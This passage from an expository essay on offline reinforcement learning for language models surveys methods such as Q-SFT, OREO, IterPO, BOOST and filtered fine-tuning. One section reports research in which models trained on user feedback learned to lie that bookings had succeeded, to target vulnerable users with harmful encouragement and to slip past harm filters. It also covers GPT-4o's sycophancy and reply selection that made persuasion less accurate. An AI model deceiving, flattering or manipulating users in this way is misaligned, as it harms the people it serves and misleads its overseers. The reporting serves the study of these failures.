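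For the language games, Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a program does chores through text commands, also supplies images, so they used a model that takes both text and images. The ALFWorld row shows the unweighted average of the success rates they report for six types of chore.

| Task | Imitation | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
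| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

In Twenty Questions, Q-SFT needed about four fewer questions than the programs that produced the data. In ALFWorld, ILQL did worse than imitation, which is the kind of failure Hong and colleagues set out to fix. In chess, none of the three trained models matched the recorded games' average reward of 0.21.

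If Q-SFT's advantage comes from reusing pretrained probabilities, it should grow with a better pretrained model. The researchers tested this by training GPT-2 models two and five times as large on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data. Q-SFT's lead over ILQL was clearer with the larger models. This supports their explanation, though the test covers only one game and one family of old models.

### Finding the wrong step in a solution

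A mathematical solution often fails because of one bad step. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) introduce a method called OREO, which trains a critic and a policy together to find such steps. It starts from a version of the Bellman equation that includes the KL penalty:

V(s) − V(s′) = r(s, a) − β · log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

Here π₀ is the reference model, and V is the expected reward minus the expected penalty. The equation holds for every token exactly when π is the best policy under the penalty and V is its value.

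The router example with β = 0.5 shows how this works if we treat a whole reply as one action. The best policy raised the probability of the right fix from 0.2 to about 0.65 and lowered that of the apology from 0.8 to about 0.35. Nothing follows the reply, so V(s′) = 0. For the fix, the equation gives V(s) = 1 − 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) ≈ 0.41. For the apology, it gives V(s) = 0 − 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) ≈ 0.41. Both replies give the same value, which is the net score of the best mixture. If the policy were wrong, the two values would differ, and OREO trains the networks to remove such differences.

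OREO can learn from a single attempt labelled right or wrong, whereas DPO needs two replies to the same prompt. OREO also applies the equation from every token to the end of the solution, so its critic learns a value at each token. In one example, a solution wrongly states that Betty now has "$50 + $30 = $80". The critic's estimate falls from 0.816 before that step to 0.385 after it, an advantage of −0.431.

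On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 47.5 per cent right after supervised fine-tuning, 50.3 per cent after further training on successful attempts only, and 52.5 per cent with OREO. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems, the figures were 73.5, 74.9 and 77.3 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, OREO beat training on successes by about two points on each test. The gain was larger in ALFWorld households that the model had not seen in training, where it completed 79.1 per cent of tasks with OREO and 68.7 per cent with training on successes. In familiar households, the two methods did almost equally well.

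Scoring only the complete solution gave worse results than scoring each token. Scoring each reasoning step worked about as well as scoring each token, so the benefit seems to come from locating the error within the solution, and finding the exact token may not matter much.

The critic can also guide a search after training. At each step, the program extends each of several partial solutions in several ways and keeps those with the highest values. With seven partial solutions, this search raised accuracy on a sample of MATH problems by 17.9 per cent relative to always taking the model's most probable token. The search takes much more computation per problem, so this figure is not comparable with the gains from training alone.

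### When the only reward comes at the end

Q-learning can fail completely when no reward arrives before the end. Wang, Shen and colleagues studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), using a toy problem they could analyse mathematically. A map has 100 places with one-way roads between some of them. A very small transformer receives a start and a destination and writes a route, one place per token. They first trained the transformer to imitate random routes, then applied either Q-learning or policy gradients. Policy gradient methods, which include most current reinforcement learning for language models, directly raise the probability of sampled actions that led to reward.

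When the model was rewarded only for a completely valid route, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero. Suppose the model jumps from place 3 to place 7 although no road connects them. The route will earn nothing, but the Bellman equation sets the value of the jump equal to the value of being at place 7. In this small model, that value depends only on the current place and the destination, so it is the same whether or not the model got there by road. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that wherever such training converges, every move except one straight to the destination has the same value.

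Giving a reward at each step solved the problem. The model now received a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and an immediate penalty of 1 for using a road that doesn't exist. Q-learning then did better than policy gradients on new pairs of places. It worked about equally well when an older version of the model had written the training routes, which is encouraging for offline use.

Q-learning also preserved variety. If three roads all lead towards the destination, it gives each a value of 1, so training doesn't push the model to drop any of them. Policy gradients reinforce a route more often if it happens to come up more often. Without a KL penalty, the model trained with policy gradients came to produce a single route for each pair of places, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Adding the penalty preserved more routes but limited the model's accuracy.

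Other critics have learned from a single final reward without this collapse, including OREO's on mathematics and ILQL's on Reddit. A larger model can use the whole text and may detect an earlier mistake. OREO also compares each value with the recorded result of the solution, so it doesn't rely on a long chain of estimates to carry the result backwards.

### A stronger critic in 2026

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, ask why critics have been much less useful for language models than for games and robots. A critic given half a solution has to predict both the right answer and how this particular model is likely to continue. It learns little about either from a single right-or-wrong label per solution.

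One remedy is to give the critic other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong, so that it can compare the half-finished solution with successful and failed ones. The policy never receives these attempts, so they are needed only during training. The critic's input must not include the result of the attempt it is evaluating, because the critic would repeat that result as the value of every token. When the result was included in an experiment, the critic's training error fell to zero and its values became useless.

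The critic was trained on 32 stored attempts per problem, all by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its accuracy was measured by stopping solutions at various points and having the model finish each one eight times. In the middle third of a solution, where prediction is hardest, the extra attempts cut the critic's error from 0.29 to 0.12.

The researchers then used 1,024 attempts to train the model with PPO, a standard policy gradient method that uses a critic. A setting called λ controls how much PPO relies on the critic. A token's credit depends mainly on the final result when λ is near 1, and equals the change in the critic's estimate, V(s′) − V(s), when λ is 0. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model scored 9.5 per cent before this training.

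| Critic | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| Shown other attempts | 16.6 | 29.3 |

Relying fully on an ordinary critic made the result worse, but relying fully on the better critic gave the highest score in the study. GRPO, a widely used method without a critic, reached 19.0 per cent with the same number of new attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because it had also learned from the large store of old attempts. But training the model on the successful attempts in that store gave only 13.0 per cent, so the store was much more useful for training the critic.

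The experiment used only one small model, one subject and one round of training with a fixed critic. It also doesn't show stitching, because the critic estimates how well the existing model would do from each point rather than searching for the best continuation in the data, as Q-learning does.

ILQL's losses are also still used. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, applied them to whole actions in ALFWorld. Their 7-billion-parameter model completed 97 per cent of unfamiliar tasks, against 77 per cent for the best earlier method they list. Much of that gain came from their way of breaking up the tasks, which already beat the earlier methods with imitation alone.

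### Why most training does without a Q-function

Most current reinforcement learning for language models either uses a critic only to judge whether a result was better than expected or has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a right answer scores 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences and gives every token in an answer the same credit. This is crude because a correct solution may contain a useless detour, but GRPO needs no second network and avoids a critic's errors. The results with the ordinary critic at λ = 0 show how harmful those errors can be.

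A separate Q-function is also less useful for text than for robots. Adding a token to a reply leads to exactly one new text, so the Q of a token is the V of the text that includes it, plus any immediate reward. An estimate of V is therefore enough to evaluate each token the model wrote. Q is more convenient for comparing all the possible next tokens at once, which ILQL does when generating text, but policy gradient methods don't need that comparison.

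Finally, GRPO suits the tasks that developers have concentrated on. A computer can easily check a mathematical answer or run a program's tests, so sampling eight new attempts is often easier than training a reliable critic. A support desk can't repeat a conversation eight times with the same customer, so the case for learning values from old records is stronger there.

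## Can models learn from recorded conversations?

Offline methods seemed most promising for tutoring, technical support and negotiation, because practicing with people live is slow and the reward depends on what the other person does later.

Testing a model is as awkward as training it, because someone has to talk to the finished model, often thousands of times. Most researchers have therefore used language models in place of people.

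### A benchmark with simulated partners

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) provides eight tasks, each with a fixed dataset for training and a simulator for testing. Five are text games, such as mazes, Wordle and chess, and three are conversations. In Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an object. In Guess My City, it can also ask open questions about the partner's home town. In Car Dealer, it tries to sell a car at a high price.

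Language models wrote both sides of the recorded conversations. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 dialogues for each guessing game. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 medium to ask questions and another to answer them, and had the two produce 100,000 dialogues by talking to each other. They made the 19,000 Car Dealer conversations in a similar way.

The benchmark compares ILQL with Monte Carlo, a simpler way of learning values. At each token, a Monte Carlo critic learns to predict the total reward over the rest of the recorded conversation. It doesn't use the Bellman equation, so it never learns one estimate from another. This makes it weaker in principle, because it can only average over how the recorded speakers continued, as in the film-review example. Both methods use their values to adjust an imitation model's probabilities.

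In the table, 0 is the lowest possible reward, 50 is the dataset's average and 100 is the highest possible reward.

| Method | Twenty Questions | Guess My City | Car Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.1 | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| Imitation of the best conversations | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.8 |
| Monte Carlo values | 87.1 | 88.0 | 57.2 |
| ILQL | 82.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 |
| PPO, practising on the simulator | 72.9 | 49.9 | 50.5 |
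| GPT-4 with examples in its prompt | 95.7 | 92.3 | 53.5 |

Learning values clearly helped in the guessing games, but ILQL did worse than Monte Carlo in all three conversation tasks, and worse than imitating the best conversations in Car Dealer. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that learning through the Bellman equation is harder to scale to complex language. ILQL did better than Monte Carlo in the mazes, scoring 99.9 against 75.0. No recorded route there led all the way from the start to the goal, so a method had to combine parts of different routes. ILQL beat plain imitation on every task, though by only 0.1 points in chess.

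Although PPO could practise on the simulator, it did worse than Monte Carlo in all three conversations. Its training was unstable and used fewer than 100,000 samples, so this is weak evidence against live practice in general. GPT-4 did better than the trained GPT-2 models in both guessing games without any training on them, but a trained GPT-2 did better in Car Dealer.

### Treating each reply as one decision

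Firms seldom train models entirely offline or entirely online. They release a model, log its conversations for days or weeks, retrain it and release it again. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues present IterPO, a method for this cycle that reduces learning over many turns to repeatedly learning single replies.

Each round has two steps. In the first, a network learns from the logged conversations to predict how much reward will follow, given the conversation so far and the model's next reply. This is Monte Carlo learning again, with a whole reply as the action. In the second step, the model writes several candidate replies at points in the logged conversations, and GRPO trains it with the network's predictions as rewards. Nobody has to answer these candidates, because the network predicts the reward that would follow each one.

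This improves whole conversations, not just single replies. The predictions assume that the old model writes all the later replies. Suppose that at every point the new model's replies score at least as well on average as the old model's. Then the expected reward can't fall if the new model writes the first reply and the old model writes the rest. It also can't fall if the new model then writes the second reply too, and so on until it writes them all. The guarantee is exact only if the predictions are exact.

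A developer could repeat the two steps on the same log, but each improvement moves the model towards replies that the log doesn't cover. IterPO therefore improves the model once and then collects new conversations, so only the training within each round is offline.

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. Two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model negotiated with each other, and only one learned. The reward shrinks by a tenth with each turn, so a deal worth 1 counts for 0.73 in the fourth turn and 0.48 in the eighth.

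On new scenarios, IterPO scored highest in five of the six games. In Deal or No Deal, where two sides divide a set of objects, it raised the score from 0.52 to 0.70. Imitating successful conversations gave 0.50, and ArCHer, a method whose critic resembles ILQL's, gave 0.60. In the sixth game, about dividing camping supplies, IterPO scored 0.45, while a method that learns from whole conversations labelled as successes or failures scored 0.54. In a game of haggling over Craigslist goods, IterPO scored 0.55 and a version of GRPO that ignored later turns scored 0.54, so planning ahead seems to have mattered little there.

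The trained model reached deals sooner, and the deals were better even before the discount for time. In two of the games, it revealed its own priorities less often, made more use of what its partner had said, and conceded low-value points to win valuable ones. The researchers had not shown it these tactics. Training required a starting model that already reached some agreements, since a model that always walks away earns no reward to learn from.

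### Inventing more conversations

If a firm has only a few hundred recorded conversations, it can use a language model to generate more, but adding them to the training data often makes results worse. In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026), ILQL did worse in five of seven tests when generated conversations were added to a log.

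Their method, BOOST, gives every conversation a weight, whether recorded or invented. The weight rises if training on that conversation improves the value estimates for a small set of held-out records, which come from the kinds of task the model will face. In Twenty Questions with little data and a Monte Carlo critic, the score was the number of questions left when the model found the object:

| Training data | Questions left |
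|---|---|
| Log alone | 1.01 |
| Log and invented conversations | 1.01 |
| Log, with learned weights | 2.90 |
| Log and invented conversations, with learned weights (BOOST) | 3.46 |

So most of the gain came from weighting the existing records. With about ten times as much data, adding invented conversations to the weighted log helped in only three of six tests. The researchers also tried weights chosen by Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the one being trained, and these gave a score of 1.06. Apparently a capable model can rate a conversation highly even when it is of little use for training.

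The comparison with unweighted training may overstate the benefit of BOOST's weighting, because BOOST also trains the model directly on the held-out records. Another method that used the same records, but learned only one weight for the log and one for the invented data, scored 2.80. Language models also wrote the "recorded" conversations in this test, so it doesn't show how much BOOST would gain from a log of real people's conversations.

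### What a transcript leaves out

A customer who types "OK, thanks" may have a working router or may have given up. The right reply depends on which is true, but the text doesn't show it. Levine leaves open whether existing algorithms can handle such hidden states at scale.

Suppose that 70 per cent of customers who type "OK, thanks" have a working router. A critic will then give the situation a value of about 0.7, which is the right average even though the true value for each customer is either 1 or 0. The best reply may be to ask whether the router's light is green, but we can estimate the value of that question from the log only if some employees asked it.

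The LMRL-Gym mazes give a rough idea of how much hidden information lowers performance, though a customer's mood is surely harder to infer than a position in a maze. In one version the text states the player's position, and in the other the player has to work it out from earlier moves. Without the stated position, ILQL's score fell from 99.9 to 76.3 and Monte Carlo's from 75.0 to 52.4.

The recorded speaker may also have known something that isn't in the log. Suppose half the customers have a damaged cable and half have a wrong setting. A line test on the employee's screen shows which it is, but the log contains only the chat. The employee sends an engineer to the first group and gives the second group new settings. Each remedy works every time it is used in the log, so a critic gives both a value of 1. A model that can't see the line test will choose the right remedy only half the time,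 and more chats of the same kind won't correct its estimates.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a related mistake using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from the expert's choices and their results, but not from what the expert knew. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because the box the expert opened always held the prize. It wrongly treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The prize is still equally likely to be in either box, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

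Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They distinguish it from the misleading averages in the router example, which statisticians call observational confounding. In both cases, a fact missing from the log influenced the recorded choice. A support model could make both errors, overrating the offer of an engineer and then, after making the offer, continuing as if it had established that the cable is damaged.

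The simplest solution is to record what the employee saw. Another is to learn from the model's own conversations, as IterPO does. In those conversations, the model's choices can't depend on a screen it has never seen, so the results show how well each remedy works when the model chooses it without the line test.

### Errors that build up over many steps

A critic that learns through the Bellman equation passes value back one step at a time, and each step can add an error. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve this problem. They trained standard offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with datasets ranging from 1 million recorded steps, a common size in this field, to 1 billion.

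The researchers removed other difficulties as far as they could. The programs received exact positions instead of camera images, and the data covered the skills they needed. Still, none of the standard methods solved all four tasks with a billion steps of data, and all of them failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. A network 35 times as large didn't solve the problem either. The methods generally improved as the dataset grew when the task used two cubes instead of eight, with data from the same source.

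Park and colleagues isolated the cause with a simpler experiment, in which a program has to get through a long row of positions with two buttons at each. The correct button moves it forward one place, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up the actual rewards over 64 recorded steps before it relies on an estimate. For a row of 4,096 positions, the second version shortens the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64. If every link added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be about 41 for ordinary Q-learning and 0.64 for the 64-step version.

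Ordinary Q-learning got worse faster than the other version as the row got longer. Its estimates were much further from the true values, but a developer who watched only the training error would have missed this, because both versions matched their own training targets about equally well.

Shortening the chain also helped on many of the robot tasks. Others, including the eight cubes, benefited from dividing the work between one policy that picks an intermediate goal and another that reaches it. SHARSA, a method that does both, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it solved none of them completely. Shortening the chain works best when the recorded actions within each stretch are already nearly optimal, because the critic takes those actions as they are.

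The same reasoning applies to text as to these robots. In a conversation where the model writes 20 replies of 50 tokens each, ILQL has to pass value back through 1,000 tokens. IterPO's critic treats each reply as one action, which leaves 20 steps, and it learns directly from the final result instead of passing value back from step to step. Having to pass value back through so many tokens may be part of why ILQL did worse than Monte Carlo in the LMRL-Gym conversations.

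### Partners who are not people

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated partner's answers may often differ greatly from a person's. They intend the benchmark for comparing algorithms, not for measuring how well a model talks to people. GPT-4 succeeded in the guessing games, and they think this is because the simulator learned from dialogues written by GPT-3.5, a close relative of GPT-4. A high score may therefore partly reflect how similar the two models are.

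The negotiation results carry a similar risk, because IterPO's partner was a copy of the model it started from. IterPO learned to propose a complete deal early, which worked on that partner but might make a human buyer feel rushed and leave.

A model trained on real records avoids this problem during training, but someone still has to test it. Only ratings by real people showed that Jaques and colleagues' chatbots had become no better despite earning higher rewards. A simulator that computes only the intended reward can't reveal such a failure.

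### When the reward is someone's reaction

In his blog post arguing for offline learning, Levine also warned that it could produce bots that persuade and deceive. A tutor may reasonably make a lesson seem more interesting than it is, and a support agent may reasonably talk a customer into trying one more fix. But the same training could also be used for advertising, sales or disinformation, where Levine expected it to work much better than imitation. Even with a well-meant reward, a support bot may learn to convince customers that their problems are solved instead of solving them.

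Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can produce. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, they retrained the model on the ratings and collected a new batch, much as in IterPO.

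In one scenario, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Another scenario imitated therapy. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a few gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while it treated everyone else properly. In the main experiment, the background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to single them out when the researchers removed that description.

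The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the scenarios to reward bad behaviour, so we can't use the study to estimate how common such manipulation would be. The study does show that manipulation can emerge even when only a small group of users is susceptible to it. Harmful behaviour also emerged in models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI reported in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

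According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It could not say how much each change contributed.

OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy in its checks before release. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. Those reactions came from the same kind of judgement that had gone into the reward, so they were a poor way to find the reward's flaws.

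### Learning persuasion from real conversations

The clearest evidence that a model can learn from recorded conversations with real people comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with language models that tried to change their minds. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

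The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts, at each turn, how much a reply will change the person's opinion. In new conversations, the unchanged language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies per turn, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. CHAI chose its bargaining replies in much the same way, but this study's test partners were people.

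With open models, choosing replies in this way increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 percentage points. A small model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could have been chance. As Levine's argument would suggest, using a learned prediction of the outcome worked better than imitating the best examples.

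The same selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89. The reward model chose replies only for their expected persuasive effect and had no information about accuracy. The chosen replies contained more factual claims, and across the experiments, conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive.

The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large model to make up facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims. If so, a reward that also penalised false claims might reduce the model's persuasiveness only a little, though the researchers did not test this.

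The average gain was only 0.63 points for commercial models, which were already extensively trained. Their candidate replies may have been so similar that using the reward model to choose among them made little difference. But such models can be very persuasive without it. A newer version of GPT-4o changed opinions by almost 12 points on average, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

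### Safeguards, and reading the log first

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Even without these examples, the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no worse than the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

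The other safeguard used a second language model to remove conversations it rated as harmful before training. This often helped, and none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter detected less reliably. In the therapy scenario, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

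OpenAI first changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let behaviour problems block a release even if the measurements look good. Levine had suggested a defence for people talking to a bot, which would infer the bot's hidden aims from what it writes, but in 2022 that field of research was still largely hypothetical.

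As a further safeguard, offline training lets the developer inspect the whole dataset before the model learns from it. A firm can look for employees who lied to close a sale, check whether "solved" means that the router worked or only that the customer stopped writing, and correct the rewards. Penalising bad conversations may work better than deleting them, since ILQL learned to avoid toxic comments most reliably when it had seen them with a penalty attached. The model also cannot discover a new trick during training by trying it on customers. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model could try new tricks in every round, which gave it repeated chances to find one that the filter would miss.

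Inspection can miss manipulation, though. Suppose 2 per cent of the 20,000 support chats, or 400, contain it. Someone who reads 100 chats at random will find about two cases on average, and has a 13 per cent chance of finding none. A language model can read all 20,000, but the booking experiment suggests that it will overlook the subtler cases.

Stitching makes inspection harder still, because the trained model may do something that no single chat contains. Suppose one employee asks customers about their worries and then reassures them, while another sells an expensive upgrade to customers who have already said they are worried about their connection. An inspector could reasonably approve both chats, but a model rewarded for sales could learn from them to find out what worries a customer and then use it to sell the upgrade.

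## Is it enough to keep the good examples?

Fine-tuning on the best recorded episodes has so far appeared mostly as a baseline, and other methods have often outperformed it. ILQL did so on dialogues about pictures once the reward changed, and in the persuasion experiments a learned prediction of the outcome worked better. Developers still widely fine-tune on the best episodes because this needs no critic and no change to the training software, only a different choice of data. In *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) motivated the approach by noting that supervised learning had been extremely successful, while methods such as Q-learning were still hard to apply to new problems.

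### Filtering, weighting and labelling

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives a small example of what filtering can achieve. A player chooses between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, while the left one gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The data comes from a player who chose at random. Out of 100 pulls, about 50 on the right and 25 on the left were rewarded, and filtered fine-tuning keeps only those 75. A model that imitates them pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, compared with 3/4 for the random player and 1 for a player who always pulls right.

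We could instead keep every pull and weight it by exp(R/β), where R is its reward. The best policy under a KL penalty changes each reply's probability by this same factor. With β = 0.5, a pull that paid counts about 7.4 times as much as one that didn't, and the model learns to pull right 64 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero, the pulls that didn't pay lose all their influence, but the share of right pulls rises only to two-thirds, the same as with the filter.

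Keeping only the good examples counts a lucky pull on the left as much as a pull on the right. Weighting by advantage removes the effect of luck by using each lever's average payout (1 for the right, 0.5 for the left) instead of the result of a single pull. The share of right pulls is then 73 per cent with β = 0.5 and over 99 per cent with β = 0.1. But those averages must be estimated, which again requires a critic, or at least several attempts from the same starting point.

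A third approach, which Decision Transformer uses, keeps all the data and labels each example with its reward. For the router company, this could mean writing "solved" or "not solved" at the top of each chat in the log and starting every new chat with "solved". In the lever example, a perfectly trained model given the label for a reward of 1 pulls right two-thirds of the time, because two-thirds of the pulls that produced that reward were on the right. Although the model was also trained on the failures, the "success" label makes it produce the same mixture of pulls that the filter would have kept.

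Luck matters in text too, even when the same reply always gets the same score, because the opening step of a mathematical solution affects only the chance of reaching the right answer. A good opening may lead to the right answer nine times in ten and a poor one three times in ten. A filter that keeps correct solutions can't distinguish the two openings when both happen to succeed.

### What filtered fine-tuning maximises

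Filtering does have a mathematical justification. Let μ be the behaviour policy, π the model in training and R(y) the reward for a reply y. The model's expected reward can be written as an average over replies from the log:

J(π) = average over y from μ of [ π(y)/μ(y) · R(y) ]

The ratio corrects for the fact that μ wrote the replies. For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x, and the two sides are equal only at x = 1. Putting the ratio in place of x gives

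J(π) ≥ average over y from μ of [ R(y) · log π(y) ] + a constant

as long as no reward is negative. If every reward is 0 or 1, the bad replies drop out of the average. What remains is the log-probability of the good replies, which is exactly what ordinary fine-tuning on them maximises. So filtered fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Qin and Springenberg take the inequality from older work on robot learning and argue that researchers have made too little use of it for language models.

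The bound is exact when π equals μ and gets looser as the model moves away. For the levers, it works out as follows:

| Chance of pulling right | True expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | minus infinity |

The bound peaks at two-thirds, so training stops there, although the true reward keeps rising past that point. A model that never pulls left gives zero probability to the 25 left pulls in the filtered data, so the bound, which uses the logarithm of that probability, falls to minus infinity.

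How much keeping only the good examples hurts performance depends on the data. On recordings of an expert controlling a simulated hopping robot, filtered fine-tuning scored 111.2 and conservative Q-learning scored 105.4. On recordings from another program's training run, which mix good and bad attempts, filtered fine-tuning scored 79.0 and conservative Q-learning scored 95.0.

### Generating and filtering in turn

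One way to tighten the bound is to collect new data from the improved model. ReST (reinforced self-training) did this in 2023, and STaR followed a similar pattern in 2022. The model writes many answers, a reward model or a checker removes the poor ones, the model trains on the rest, and the cycle repeats.

In the lever example, the filter keeps every right pull and half of the left ones, so the odds of pulling right double each round, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1 and so on. After ten rounds, the model pulls right 99.9 per cent of the time, but each round requires a fresh batch of pulls.

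*Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web-browsing programs, notes that only the limited number of training rounds keeps the model near its starting point in this loop. It also reports that such methods are simple and fairly successful but tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

Qin and Springenberg imitate the later rounds without collecting new data. After one round with the levers, the model pulls right with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, so each right pull in the filtered log gets a weight of (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and each left pull gets (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The weights raise the odds in the log from 2:1 to 4:1, the same as a second round of fresh pulls would. In text, such a weight is a product over thousands of tokens and can easily become huge or shrink to almost zero, so the researchers keep the weights within a narrow range.

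They tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model with 1,000 carefully chosen solutions written by a stronger model. Ordinary fine-tuning on these solutions scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and the weighted version scored 66.7 per cent, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The researchers couldn't see the stronger model's probabilities, so they used their own starting model as a guess for μ.

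The gain was smaller in an outside test. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports an average score of 31.86 for the weighted version on five mathematics benchmarks in an offline setting, compared with 30.28 for plain fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, one small model did worse with the weights than without them.

Fresh data may be hard to replace by reweighting old data. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), a 12-billion-parameter model practised mathematics in conversation with a teacher model that knew the answers. One copy learned from a single batch of conversations, filtered to keep the successes, and another trained with GRPO on new conversations throughout. On a test that reveals a mathematics problem piece by piece, accuracy rose from 62.7 per cent to 67.1 with filtering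 and to 69.9 with GRPO. But GRPO also learned from failed conversations, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from fresh data.

### What wrong answers add

Another weakness of filtering by the final answer is that it keeps some flawed solutions. A solution may contain an irrelevant step, or two mistakes that cancel out, and still end with the right number. The model then learns the bad steps along with the good ones.

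Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured how much this matters and whether wrong answers can help. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve new problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on increasing numbers of these solutions. Accuracy improved slowly. According to the curves they fitted, ten times as many problems would cut the error rate by about 29 per cent on GSM8K and 11 per cent on the harder MATH.

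Next, the fine-tuned model tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept up to four different correct solutions. Training on these helped as much as doubling the number of invented problems. A model's own solutions seem easier for it to learn without memorising than the originals, even though a stronger model wrote those. Yet when the researchers added more and more of these solutions for the same problems, the gains levelled off or even reversed, which they attribute to the bad steps.

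Setlur and colleagues used DPO to learn from the wrong solutions. Pairing correct solutions with arbitrary wrong ones helped little as the number of problems grew. They got better results by finding the step where each wrong solution went off course. Suppose a model solves an equation six times in ten after setting it up correctly, but almost never after then dropping a minus sign. The dropped sign is the "first pit". Each training pair contains a correct solution and a wrong one cut off just after the pit, so that training penalizes the step that caused the failure. The researchers show that this amounts to weighting steps by their advantage.

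With such pairs, the model did as well as it would have if trained only on the stronger models' correct solutions to eight times as many invented problems. The model's own correct solutions already accounted for a factor of two, so the wrong ones added roughly another factor of four. The eightfold figure counts problems, not computation, and finding each pit takes extra sampling because the model has to finish the solution several times from different steps. The result also comes from small models and two sets of mathematics problems. Still, it suggests that keeping only correct solutions discards much of what a model could learn from a batch of attempts.

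### Why pushing answers down can run away

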